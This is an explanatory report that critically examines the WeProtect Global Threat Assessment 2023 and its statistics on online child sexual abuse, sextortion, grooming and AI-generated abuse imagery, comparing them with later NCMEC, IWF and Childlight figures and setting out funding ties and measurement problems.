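# The WeProtect Global Threat Assessment 2023 and its findings on generative AI

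## What the report is and how it was made

The *Global Threat Assessment 2023* is a report on the sexual exploitation and abuse of children online. The WeProtect Global Alliance, an international body of governments, companies and charities, published it on 17 October 2023 as the fourth in a series that began in 2018. Its main claim about AI is that since early 2023 offenders have used generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) to make sexual abuse imagery of children, and that such cases are increasing.

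Shailey Hingorani, Maddi Gore and Natalia Greene researched and wrote the Assessment. Its main text is 55 pages long, followed by a glossary and more than 480 notes. The four chapters cover children and what puts them at risk, the forms of abuse, technology and its regulation, and the response of governments, companies and police. Two members of an Australian youth council, aged 14 and 15, wrote the foreword. According to the WeProtect Global Alliance's *Annual Review 2023* (2023), the Assessment came out in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and French.

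### The Alliance

The Alliance was formed from two government projects. The European Commission and the US Department of Justice launched the first, the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online, on 5 December 2012. Its member countries promised to identify victims, prosecute offenders, raise awareness and reduce the supply of abuse images, according to the Commission's *We Protect Global Alliance to End Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. The British government set up the second, WePROTECT, in 2014. WePROTECT's backers announced a merger at a summit in Abu Dhabi in November 2015. Britain, the United States and the Commission had formalised it by 23 March 2016, according to a UK Government press release of that date, *WePROTECT*.

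The merged body was part of the British government for its first years. It left on 1 April 2020 with funding from private foundations, and its members then included 97 governments, 27 technology companies and 31 civil society organisations, according to the WeProtect Global Alliance's *WePROTECT's transition to an independent organisation* (2020). It still had a link to the Home Office through Iain Drennan, its executive director since the separation, who had previously led the ministry's international work on child sexual abuse (WeProtect Global Alliance staff page).

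The Assessment gives the WeProtect Global Alliance's membership in 2023 as more than 250. By the end of that year the Alliance counted 276 members: 102 governments, 70 companies, 94 civil society organisations and 10 intergovernmental bodies. The number of governments had hardly changed since 2020, while the number of companies had more than doubled and that of civil society groups had tripled. The Alliance's *Who we are* now puts the total above 300. So the governments and companies that the Assessment urges to act are largely the Alliance's own members.

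The WeProtect Global Alliance had an income of €1,588,742 in 2023, according to its *Annual report 2023*. The Oak Foundation, a private grant-maker, provided €553,829, a little over a third of the total. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation that also sells software, provided €288,135, up from €37,535 the year before. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation provided €285,316 and the European Union €147,222. No big technology company is among the named donors for 2023, though Snap, the owner of Snapchat, later agreed to give €100,000.

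Earlier editions of the Assessment appeared in 2018, 2019 and 2021. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, described the 2018 edition as a baseline for judging whether later interventions worked. The 2019 edition came out at a summit that the Alliance held with the African Union and the British government, which the 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights attends WePROTECT summit to tackle online child sexual exploitation* describes. However, the series is a poor way to measure change over time because its sources vary between editions. The 2023 edition added new data from several partners, but its only worldwide survey figure dates from 2021.

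### Terms and main data sources

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of anyone under 18. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it depicts a real child. The Assessment often uses the broader phrase "computer-generated imagery", or CGI, for the same thing. "Self-generated" material is imagery that children produce of themselves, sometimes willingly and sometimes under pressure or deception. The Alliance puts the term in quotation marks because not everyone in the field accepts it. Grooming is building contact with a child in order to sexually abuse or exploit them. Financial sextortion, which the Assessment calls "financial sexual extortion", is demanding money from a victim by threatening to share sexual images of them.

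The arguments about what companies should do use four technical terms. A hash list is a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which lets a company find copies without anyone viewing them. It cannot detect images that nobody has catalogued, so for those companies use classifiers, programs that estimate whether a picture belongs to a given category. Classifiers make mistakes. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the service provider cannot check it against a hash list in transit. Safety by Design means building protections for users into a product from the start instead of adding them after harm has occurred.

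Three organisations supply much of the relevant data. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives most of the reports of suspected abuse that companies make worldwide. It handled just over 32 million reports in 2022, 87% more than in 2019. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline whose analysts assess reported web pages and have illegal images removed. They grade what they find from Category A, the most severe, to Category C. According to the WeProtect Global Alliance, the IWF gets 90% of its money from its members, most of them private companies.

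The third is Thorn, which the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore founded in 2012. It surveys young people about their lives online and studies offender communities. It also develops and sells scanning technology that uses AI, as IJ4EU's *The Data Trap* describes.

### Method and contributors

The Alliance had a staff of about eleven and spent about €1.5 million a year, so it could not measure online abuse across the world by itself. The Assessment is mainly a synthesis of existing studies. It also draws on 26 interviews with police, child safety advocates, academics, people from technology companies and survivors. These were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer started from set questions but could follow up freely. The interviewees were chosen to fill gaps that emerged during the work. Member organisations contributed case studies, and several partners supplied their own data, including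 a UN office, the Tech Coalition (an industry group) and the monitoring company Crisp.

PA Consulting, a British consultancy, contributed heavily to the report. The notes cite each interview only as a "PA Consulting engagement" with a named organisation on a given date, so readers cannot check what the interviewee said. PA Consulting's *WePROTECT Global Alliance* describes the firm's earlier work for the Alliance, which included coordinating the first Assessment, widening the scope of the next, and drawing up the plan by which the Alliance left the British government. PA Consulting's *Global Threat Assessment 2023* (2023) calls the earlier reports "our 2018, 2019, and 2021 editions".

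A 15-member steering committee guided the project. Five members came from companies: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the social app Yubo, and two smaller firms, Yoti and GamerSafer. NCMEC, whose figures open the summary, was also on the committee. The wider list of contributors includes Google, which makes generative AI, as well as OnlyFans and Aylo, whose businesses are largely adult content. A box on page 49 cites OnlyFans's treatment of its content moderators as good practice. Crisp, which sells online safety technology and risk intelligence, supplied the figures for three full-page "data insights", drawing partly on data from its own customers.

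Thorn's ties to the Assessment are the most complicated. In 2023 it was a funder of the Alliance, a contributor to the Assessment and the source of several studies cited there. A box on page 51 describes one of its products. The WeProtect Global Alliance lists Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, on its policy board, alongside people from Google and Snap. Thorn also had a stake in a proposed law that the Assessment discusses, the European Commission's plan to make technology companies scan uploads and private messages for CSAM. Three weeks before the Assessment came out, Fortune (2023) reported on an investigation by European news outlets into close coordination between Thorn and the commissioner behind the proposal, Ylva Johansson. The European Press Prize's *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance* adds that Thorn was pressing for a new EU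 centre that would vet scanning tools, buy them and offer them to smaller companies.

The WeProtect Global Alliance was campaigning for an EU law. It commissioned a survey of 18-year-olds in France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands "to support the case" for legislation, according to its annual report. The Assessment then used the results as evidence.

None of this makes the figures false. The Global Threat Assessment 2023 also criticises the industry, calling the sums that companies invest in child safety relatively small and comparing them with one firm's annual profit of $43 billion. Any bias is more likely to be towards detection technology. Page 41 states without qualification that companies can detect abuse in end-to-end encrypted services while preserving privacy and security. This is disputed. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal,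 warned in the European Press Prize article that governments do not grasp "just how expensive and fallible these systems are".

The acknowledgements include a disclaimer that support for the project by the steering committee or other contributors does not imply endorsement of the contents, so readers cannot cite Google or Microsoft as agreeing with the findings. The disclaimer does not address how much contributors influenced the contents.

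### Four kinds of evidence

The Global Threat Assessment 2023 mixes very different kinds of evidence, often in the same paragraph. They fall into four groups: counts of reports, surveys, observations by hotlines and monitoring firms, and expert judgement.

Counts of reports, such as NCMEC's 32 million, measure how much suspected material companies found and passed on. The total rises when companies search harder as well as when offending grows, so it cannot show how many children suffered abuse or how many people committed it. The WeProtect Global Alliance also warns that the countries with the most reports do not necessarily have the most abuse, since offenders often disguise their location.

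Surveys can reach abuse that nobody reported, but their figures depend on the question asked and who chose to answer. Economist Impact, a research company, found in 2021 that 54% of its respondents had experienced "online sexual harms" in childhood. Disrupting Harm, a study in 13 countries by ECPAT International, INTERPOL and UNICEF, estimated that between 1% (Vietnam) and 20% (the Philippines) of children were subjected to online sexual exploitation and abuse in a single year. These results are compatible because the first covers a whole childhood and a broad range of experiences, while the second covers twelve months and a narrower range. Self-selection is another problem. When a Finnish charity surveyed people who had searched for CSAM on the dark web, the part of the internet that needs special software to reach, the survey was opened 345,387 times and answered 12,720 times, a response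 rate of under 4%.

Hotlines and monitoring firms can show that a problem exists and what form it takes, often long before official statistics do, but not how common it is, because their analysts see only the places where they look. The Child Rescue Coalition, an American charity, supplied figures on an encrypted network that included more than two million chat records, all from one undercover agent on one app. Crisp's data have a similar limit, and outsiders have no access to them.

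Expert judgement can explain how a harm works and give early warning of it, but it cannot show how often the harm occurs, and the expert may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer. One example is NCMEC's forecast that reports from the larger platforms would fall by almost 80% as end-to-end encryption spread. The forecast appears among the counts and could be mistaken for one.

The Global Threat Assessment 2023 acknowledges much of this. It states on pages 47 and 48 that administrative data can underestimate the scale of the crime, and that police records, victim services and company data each give at best a partial picture. Of the 50 largest online platforms, 30 published no transparency report on the subject. In a review of 42 countries, only half had discussed or adopted agreed terminology.

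### How much of it concerns AI

The main passage on generative AI runs from partway down page 21 to partway down page 22, while grooming gets more than three pages. Page 33 has a paragraph on generative AI in a survey of new technologies, alongside gaming, virtual reality and blockchain, and page 41 has another on the need for Safety by Design. The summary mentions AI imagery as a new form of harm on page 4 and generative AI again in the first call to action on page 7. The opening lines of two chapters also refer to it in passing. Page 51 presents AI as a remedy, in a discussion of tools that could reduce the workload of moderators and police. The conclusion does not mention it.

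The evidence on pages 21 and 22 is limited. It comes from hotline and monitoring observations, press reports and expert judgement, and includes no CyberTipline count or survey of victims or offenders. Three of the passage's 16 notes cite the same interview with Google, held on 17 April 2023. All but one of the published sources date from 2023, and they were last consulted in August of that year, when the problem was a few months old.

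The WeProtect Global Alliance gave AI more weight when it later summarised the Assessment in its annual review. The review attributes the growth in online abuse since 2019 to two trends, the intensification of known forms of abuse and the emergence of new ones such as AI-generated CSAM. It measures that growth by an 87% rise in reports between 2019 and 2022. The Assessment says offenders began using generative AI to make CSAM in early 2023, so this could not have contributed to the rise.

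## The counts of reports, sextortion and grooming

The Assessment has three headline numbers: an 87% rise in reports of CSAM between 2019 and 2022, a 7,200% rise in reports of financial sextortion between 2021 and 2022, and an average of 45 minutes for a conversation in an online game to become high-risk grooming. None of them measures generative AI. The first two end in 2022, before the AI cases that the Alliance describes, and the third does not separate messages written with AI from others. The Alliance presents AI as a new addition to a problem that was already growing fast, and the first two numbers are much of its evidence for that growth.

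### The 87% rise in reports

NCMEC received just over 32 million reports in 2022, 87% more than in 2019. The WeProtect Global Alliance cites data that NCMEC sent on 31 July 2023 for this comparison. The increase implies about 17.1 million reports in 2019, so the yearly number grew by about 15 million.

A report is a notice from a company or a member of the public about suspected child sexual exploitation. It can contain any number of files, or none. The reports of 2022 included 88.3 million files, an average of nearly three per report. One offender can be the subject of many reports, and a video of a single child can lead to a thousand reports if a thousand people forward it.

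More than half of the images and nearly three quarters of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were duplicates. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Even a unique file may show abuse that happened years ago. NCMEC gives the example of one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives.

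The Alliance was careless about these units. Its press release, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Alarming escalation in child sexual abuse online revealed by Global Threat Assessment* (2023), describes an increase in "cases", which could lead readers to think the 32 million reports were 32 million crimes or children. Page 51 of the Assessment gives a figure of 88 million reports containing media files, but there were only 32 million reports, and the 88 million were files. The online summary, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2023 Data* (2023), also gives the year of the 32 million reports as 2023 instead of 2022.

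The total also depends heavily on what a few companies do. Members of the public sent about 170,000 reports in 2025, under 1% of the total, and companies sent the rest. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 did so that year, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of all reports. In 2022 the top five accounted for 93%. The total can rise by millions if one of these companies scans more thoroughly, or fall by millions if it encrypts its messages.

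Changes in the law also affect the counts. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, just as they must report CSAM. Enticement is NCMEC's category for contacting a child online to commit a sexual offence, and it includes sextortion. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes this twelvefold increase directly to the law.

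The total number of reports rose to 36.2 million in 2023, the year the Assessment came out, and fell to 20.5 million in 2024, according to Fight the New Drug, an American anti-pornography group citing NCMEC's data. In 2025 it was 21.3 million. Part of the fall came from a change in counting called "bundling", which combines reports about the same viral material. Companies also changed how they operate, and NCMEC cautioned that the lower total did not mean less harm.

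The same caution applies to the earlier rise. If changes in reporting can help cut the total by 43% in one year without showing that abuse fell, they could also have produced part of an 87% rise over three years. The size of the increase also depends on the end year. From 2019 to 2025 it was only about 25%, though bundling makes those two years hard to compare.

Some parts of the data are more informative than the total number of reports. In 2022, NCMEC passed more than 49,000 reports to police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. In 2025 it passed on more than 53,000, although the total had fallen by a third. It classed more than 4.5 million reports in 2025 as "informational", meaning that the reporting company had given too little information for police to act on or that the imagery was viral and already familiar. More than 10% of companies' reports contained too little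 information to show where the offence took place.

The 87% increase in reports is therefore weak evidence of how much abuse had grown. The Alliance notes that the true scale of abuse is probably greater than the number of reports, because much harm goes unreported. This is very likely right, but it concerns the amount of abuse in a given year, not the rate of increase.

### Financial sextortion

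The second headline number, a 7,200% increase in reports of financial sextortion, starts from a small base. NCMEC received 139 reports in 2021 and over 10,000 in 2022. That increase on 139 reports gives 10,147, so the percentage and the counts agree. But the percentage is very sensitive to any undercount in 2021. If NCMEC had recorded 1,000 reports that year, the same 2022 total would have been a rise of about 900%.

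The 139 reports are probably an undercount, because they date from before 2022, when NCMEC (2026) says it began tracking financial sextortion. Sextortion itself was not new. According to *Trends in Financial Sextortion*, an analysis of NCMEC's reports, between 3.5% and 5% of people are thought to have experienced it before adulthood, girls more often than boys. In older surveys, the demands were mostly sexual or to do with a relationship. Around 2022, more offenders wanted money and more of the known victims were boys. Some of the jump from 139 probably reflects companies and NCMEC staff learning to recognise and label this pattern.

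Better labelling cannot explain the whole increase. The FBI issued a public safety alert about an "explosion" of financial sextortion schemes in December 2022, too late to have prompted many of that year's reports. The count also kept rising after NCMEC began tracking it, to more than 36,000 reports in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about five times that for 2022, even though total CyberTipline reports fell by a third over the same period. The REPORT Act, which now requires companies to report enticement, may account for some of the latest increase. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after being victims of financial sextortion.

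So the growth is probably real, but the fivefold rise since 2022 is a better guide to it than the 73-fold rise in the year before. Financial sextortion now makes up most of the sextortion reports NCMEC receives, which numbered more than 80,000 in 2025. These reports probably cover only a small share of cases. NCJTC, an American training centre, compares the 80,000 with a survey in which one in five teenage respondents reported experiencing sextortion.

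The WeProtect Global Alliance reports that the extorters mostly approach boys aged 15 to 17, and that many known schemes originate with criminal groups in countries such as Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines. Part of its evidence on boys comes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which analysed more than 6,500 public posts by victims. Where the centre could identify the victim's gender, 98% were male. The posts came from a single online forum, whose users may differ from other victims. A less relevant figure in the same passage comes from a survey of over 1,500 victims, 46% of them children. The Alliance's data page describes them as victims of financial sextortion, but the survey dates from 2017, five years before NCMEC began tracking the financial kind, and its title refers only to "sextortion of minors".

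British data support the finding about boys. Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the children's charity NSPCC, lets people under 18 ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken offline. Boys made almost three quarters of the requests in 2022. According to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026), the service received 1,894 reports in 2025, 66% more than the year before. Analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of them, more than a third of which involved sextortion.

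The IWF has published two very different growth rates for these cases. *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) gives a figure of 394 for 2025, up 34% on 2024, with boys aged 14 to 17 making up 98%. *'On-demand premium access' to children's suffering as gangs reap profits* puts the rise since 2024 at 127%. The second figure covers all sextortion reports to the IWF, but almost all of those came through Report Remove, so the difference in scope does not obviously account for the gap. It is clearer that reports are rising than how fast. By October 2026 the year's reports had passed the total for 2025, and 95% involved boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

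These numbers are small compared with NCMEC's, and they too depend on how many children know about the service. Their advantage is that they come from children asking for help rather than from companies' scanning. The two sources have different weaknesses, but both show an increase, with boys as the main targets.

### Grooming in online games

The third headline number comes from the monitoring company Crisp, which timed how long conversations on its customers' gaming services took to get from the first message to the point where it judged them to be high-risk grooming. The average was just over 45 minutes, the shortest time was 19 seconds and the longest was 28 days. Crisp's data for the Assessment cover January to June 2023.

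The WeProtect Global Alliance's press release lists the 19-second figure among its three opening points but omits the details needed to understand it. In an exchange of only seven messages, an adult made a sexual approach to a child, who rejected it and ended the conversation. The adult was contacting many children at once, expecting that most would not respond. The Assessment's summary says offenders can "lock" children into high-risk conversations in as little as 19 seconds, but that did not happen in this case.

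The 45-minute average is also hard to interpret because Crisp does not give the number of conversations, the games they came from, the rule for deciding when a conversation became high-risk, or whether the average is a mean or a median. The last omission matters because the times vary so widely. Twenty-eight days is 40,320 minutes, almost 900 times the average. If the average is a mean and includes the 28-day case, the sample must have had at least 890 or so conversations, and unless it had many more, this one case raised the average considerably. If it is a median, half the conversations took longer, and some perhaps took days.

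Crisp could also time only the conversations it detected. Offenders often try to move a child to a private messaging app, where a company monitoring the game can no longer see the conversation. Slow grooming that continues elsewhere may therefore be missing from the data or appear shorter than it was. The sample contains only conversations that became high-risk, so it cannot show what share of children in online games encounter grooming or whether that share is rising.

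Crisp sells the kind of monitoring that a 19-second threat would seem to call for, so it has an interest in the result. The timings may still be right, but judging them requires the sample size and method. The more modest finding that some grooming takes minutes is plausible. It is also useful, because people commonly assume grooming takes weeks or months, and a moderator who reviews reports the next day will often be too late.

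The Alliance relies on other sources for the prevalence of online grooming, citing research that puts it between 9% and 19% and NSPCC figures that show an 80% rise in online grooming crimes over four years. The NSPCC figures have the same problem as NCMEC's totals, because recorded crime depends on what victims report and what police look for.

### How the surveys compare

Surveys are a useful check on the counts because they do not depend on companies' scanning. The two main surveys in the Assessment differ in both period and definition. Economist Impact's figure of 54% covers a whole childhood, while Disrupting Harm's figures, which range from 1% to 20% depending on the country, cover one year.

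The period alone can account for a large gap, because yearly risk adds up. If 12% of children suffer abuse in each year from age 12 to 17, and each year's risk is independent of earlier years, the share who suffer it at least once is 1 − 0.88⁶, or about 54%. A yearly risk of 20% would give 74%, and a risk of 1% would give 6%. The true shares would be lower, because some children suffer abuse in several years and others never do.

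The definition of harm also affects the figures. Finkelhor and colleagues (2023), whom the Alliance also cites, studied image-based sexual abuse of children in the United States and found lifetime rates between 2% and 16%, depending on the type of abuse. Both this study and Economist Impact's cover the whole of childhood, so the length of the period cannot explain why these rates are so much lower than 54%. Economist Impact measured "online sexual harms", a much wider category. In its 2023 survey of 2,000 18-year-olds in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, 68% of those who did not belong to an ethnic or racial minority had experienced at least one such harm, as had 79% of those who did. The 54% therefore does not mean that half of all children suffer what most people would call sexual abuse.

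The Disrupting Harm figures, by contrast, may be too low. The WeProtect Global Alliance describes them as minimum estimates and suggests that low figures in some countries may reflect children's reluctance to disclose abuse as well as real differences between countries. One in three of the abused children in the study had told nobody. The study also left out children aged 11 and under, who often appear in the imagery the IWF finds.

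Both surveys support the Alliance's claim that online abuse is widespread, but not its claim that abuse is increasing, because each provides a single measurement. The Assessment depends on counts of reports for evidence of an increase, and these have the difficulties described above.

The different measures for the Philippines bear little relation to one another. Disrupting Harm found that 20% of Filipino children had suffered online sexual exploitation or abuse in a year. The International Justice Mission, a charity, and the University of Nottingham estimated that about 500,000 Filipino children, roughly one in 100, were victims of trafficking for online sexual exploitation in 2022, a much narrower category. NCMEC sent the country 2,576,182 reports that year, down 19% from 3,188,793 in 2021. The Alliance's own table shows this drop, but the Alliance writes that referrals to each of the five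 countries with the most reports have risen every year. One survey and one estimate are not enough to tell whether abuse in the Philippines also fell.

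## The evidence on generative AI

The WeProtect Global Alliance had two measurements of AI-generated CSAM when it wrote the Assessment, one from Thorn and one from the IWF. The Assessment cites a Washington Post article of 19 June 2023 for its broadest claim about AI, that cases have been increasing since early 2023.

### The Thorn and IWF samples

Thorn found that less than 1% of the CSAM files shared in a sample of offender communities were photorealistic computer-generated imagery, though the volume had risen consistently since August 2022. The original source is *Generative ML and CSAM*, a June 2023 report by Thiel and colleagues, hosted by Stanford University. The Alliance does not give the number of communities or files, or explain how Thorn chose them, so less than 1% could mean a few dozen files or many thousands.

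The percentage covers only images that someone recognised as computer-generated. If some fakes passed as photographs, the true share was higher. The percentage also excludes images that offenders made but did not share. The August 2022 date is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's statement that offenders have used generative AI since early 2023. Some offenders may have begun earlier, or the sample may have included images made with older graphics software, which the term "computer-generated" also covers.

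In five weeks of 2023, the IWF investigated 29 reports of web addresses suspected of containing AI-generated abuse imagery and confirmed abuse imagery at seven of them. Some of it was in Category A, the most severe. The 29 addresses are only those that someone noticed and reported, so the figure does not measure how common such imagery is online. It also does not show how many images there were, since a single address can hold one image or hundreds. The Alliance does not explain what analysts found at the other 22 addresses. Its source is a press release in which the IWF urged the British prime minister to act.

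Seven confirmed pages are enough to establish that AI-generated CSAM existed and that trained analysts could identify it. Thorn found that the material was rare in the places it looked, but becoming more common. Neither sample can show how much of it there was in total, how many people made it, or how many real children it depicted.

### Grooming and extortion

The Alliance also lists "other cases of misuse", including the use of AI to script grooming and extortion conversations. The word "cases" suggests known incidents, but the notes cite only Thiel and colleagues and the interview with Google. The source cited for the claim that AI helps offenders avoid detection is a Europol paper on what chatbots mean for police work. The Assessment gives no count of AI-assisted grooming or sextortion.

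In 2025, NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports about "other forms" of AI use in child exploitation, such as exploitation by chat. That is about 0.2% of the 1.4 million reports of online enticement it received that year. The true number of AI-assisted conversations is probably higher, because neither a child nor a platform can easily tell whether software wrote a message. But some of the 3,000 reports may concern chats in which no child took part.

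NCMEC confirms that offenders have blackmailed children with AI-made sexual images, including children who had refused to send a real one. It does not say what share of its financial sextortion reports involve AI.

Reports from British children are a better measure of faked images. Young people increasingly report such images, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), the Report Remove service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about imagery that the child believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Those 397 were about a fifth of the 1,894 reports the service received that year. These numbers reflect what children believed, and a fake can be made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Not every such report involves blackmail.

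### The IWF's later counts

The IWF published a larger study in October 2023, the same month as the Assessment. It found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark web forum in a single month, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence and GenAI*. The difference between the earlier seven web pages and these 20,000 images does not measure growth, because the IWF got the first figure by assessing pages that others had reported and the second by examining a forum where offenders gather. The difference mainly shows how little the 29 reports could reveal about the total.

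The growth rate in the IWF's figures depends heavily on whether they count files, reports or web pages. Analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). But the number of reports containing such material rose 154%, from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Japan Times (2025) reported a 400% rise in web pages, from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025. All three rates can be right because one report or page may contain a single file or thousands.

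The kind of material also changed greatly as the total rose 14%. Of the 8,029 files in 2025, 3,443 were videos, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. The IWF's comparison figure for 2024 included only two AI videos, so nearly all of that year's roughly 7,000 files were probably still images. If so, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. The AI videos were also more severe than videos made without AI, with 65% in Category A compared with 43%.

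Still images then increased sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. IWF (2026) confirms that the half-year number exceeded the previous full year's. Subtracting the videos from the 8,029 files gives 4,586 images rather than 4,512, but the difference is too small to matter here. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, so the IWF was finding images at almost three times the 2025 rate, though only about 80% faster than in 2024 if the estimate for that year is right.

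A single large find can move these totals. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that the numbers do not represent unique children, because creators sometimes generate large sets of images of the same child. AI material is still a small part of the IWF's work, with 491 reports in 2025, compared with almost 229,000 abuse pages that it found on image-hosting services alone in 2022. The counts support the Alliance's forecast that the problem would grow. The Assessment did not discuss the arrival of realistic video.

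### Reconciling NCMEC's counts

NCMEC's AI-related numbers are far larger and harder to interpret. The CyberTipline's standard reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons, as Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A tick can mean that a file is AI-generated, that a user typed a request for abuse imagery, or that a user uploaded a known abuse image to an AI tool. It can also mean that a company found an old image in data it was preparing for model training.

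This ambiguity misled the public for months. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025, The New York Times reported 485,000 for the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. (Fight the New Drug gives NCMEC's half-year figure as more than 440,000.) Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78%, and none of them concerned AI-generated images. Amazon was scanning public web data for known CSAM before using the data to train its models, a precaution similar to one the Assessment had recommended.

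Nearly all of Amazon's reports were mistakes. A spokesperson acknowledged in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the company had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) put the year's total at 1,098,047 reports from training data. Its staff had confirmed CSAM in 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

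NCMEC's total for 2025 fell accordingly, from more than 1.5 million, as published in March 2026, to more than 400,000 in the revised version of its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | March 2026 count | Revised count |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data reports | 1.1 million | not listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data (Amazon excluded in March) | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
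| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing CSAM file | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as by chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Published total | 1.5 million+ | 400,000+ |

Amazon's retraction does not explain every change. The groups in the March count add up to about 1.43 million, about 70,000 fewer than the published total. The revised count has about 67,000 more reports in the "unclear" group, and its groups add up to 397,000, close to the new total. The most likely explanation is that NCMEC removed Amazon's reports and also moved the reports missing from its first breakdown into the unclear group. NCMEC gives no reason for the revision on the page.

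Companies scanning their training data therefore produced at least 1.11 million of the original 1.5 million reports, or about three quarters. In the revised count, they produced about 12,000, or 3%, plus an unknown share of the 200,000 unclear reports. The 12,000 probably leaves out Amazon's 4,376 confirmed cases, since NCMEC excluded Amazon when it first gave that figure.

NCMEC attributes more than 182,000 reports to offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, or generated or tried to generate it. About 145,000 of these concern users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool, and NCMEC does not say how many new images resulted. Only about 7,000 reports are in the category for generating or possessing AI-generated material. So even the 182,000 figure counts suspected misuse of AI tools, not finished images.

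Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. She was right about Amazon's reports, but the later breakdown still shows a substantial rise in the other reports. The 182,000 reports about offenders are almost 39 times the total for 2023. Some of that rise comes from better labelling, because companies could not flag a file as AI-generated on NCMEC's form until October 2023. More AI companies also look for misuse and report it. OpenAI alone sent 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, which may reflect its monitoring as much as its users' behaviour.

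### The next edition and Childlight's index

WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) was published on 11 December 2025. It concentrates on prevention and introduces a "Prevention Framework" for governments and companies. It also gives AI much more prominence than the 2023 edition did. The first point in the press release, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Experts unveil practical plan to end technology-facilitated child sexual abuse crisis* (2025), is a 1,325% rise between 2023 and 2024 in reports to NCMEC linked to AI-generated CSAM. WeProtect Global Alliance's *AI* (2025) is a guide for young people that covers fake images, blackmail and where to get help.

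The 1,325% is the increase from 4,700 to 67,000. The Alliance stopped at 2024, so it avoided the half-year figure that Amazon's reports had inflated. Amazon's reports may have inflated the 2024 figure too, because its AI unit filed 30,759 that year. If all of those were among the 67,000, the increase without them would be about 670%. The Alliance's wording is also too narrow, because the reports cover every use of the "Generative AI" box, not only generated material. Columbia Public Health's *Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Online Surges Amid Rapid Tech Change* makes a larger error in its subheading, which describes the rise in reports as a rise of more than 1,300% in the material itself.

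Childlight, a child safety institute, calculated an even higher figure in its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), with AI-related reports growing by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025. This comes from dividing NCMEC's revised 400,000 by the same 4,700, so it is not independent evidence. The researchers warned that better detection and changes in reporting may have contributed, according to Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026). They also found that only 22 of 103 countries and territories had representative surveys covering abuse both in person and through technology, which are needed to check the reports against what children experience.

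### The three problems the Alliance foresaw

In 2023 the Alliance expected AI-generated imagery to make abuse material harder to classify, to take up police time, and to enlarge the market for such material.

Classification matters because many countries, but not all, ban abuse imagery even when it shows no real child. In the others, an analyst has to establish how an image was made before knowing whether it is illegal. This has become harder, as the Alliance expected. Most of the AI material that the IWF found in the first half of 2025 was so realistic that British law required analysts to treat it as real footage. Companies have given little help in identifying AI material. From 2023 to 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in their reports to NCMEC, whose own staff labelled more than 158,000.

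NCMEC staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025, so even if all 158,000 AI files had come in that year, they would have made up about 1%. This share is close to Thorn's early figure, though it too omits fakes that nobody recognised.

The Alliance argues that police backlogs will grow because officers must investigate each realistic image in case a child is in danger, and they have no automatic way to set the synthetic ones aside. It expects children who are being abused to wait longer for help as a result. The argument is plausible, but its account of what police can and cannot do comes from the interview with Google, not from a police force. None of the later counts measures police hours or delays.

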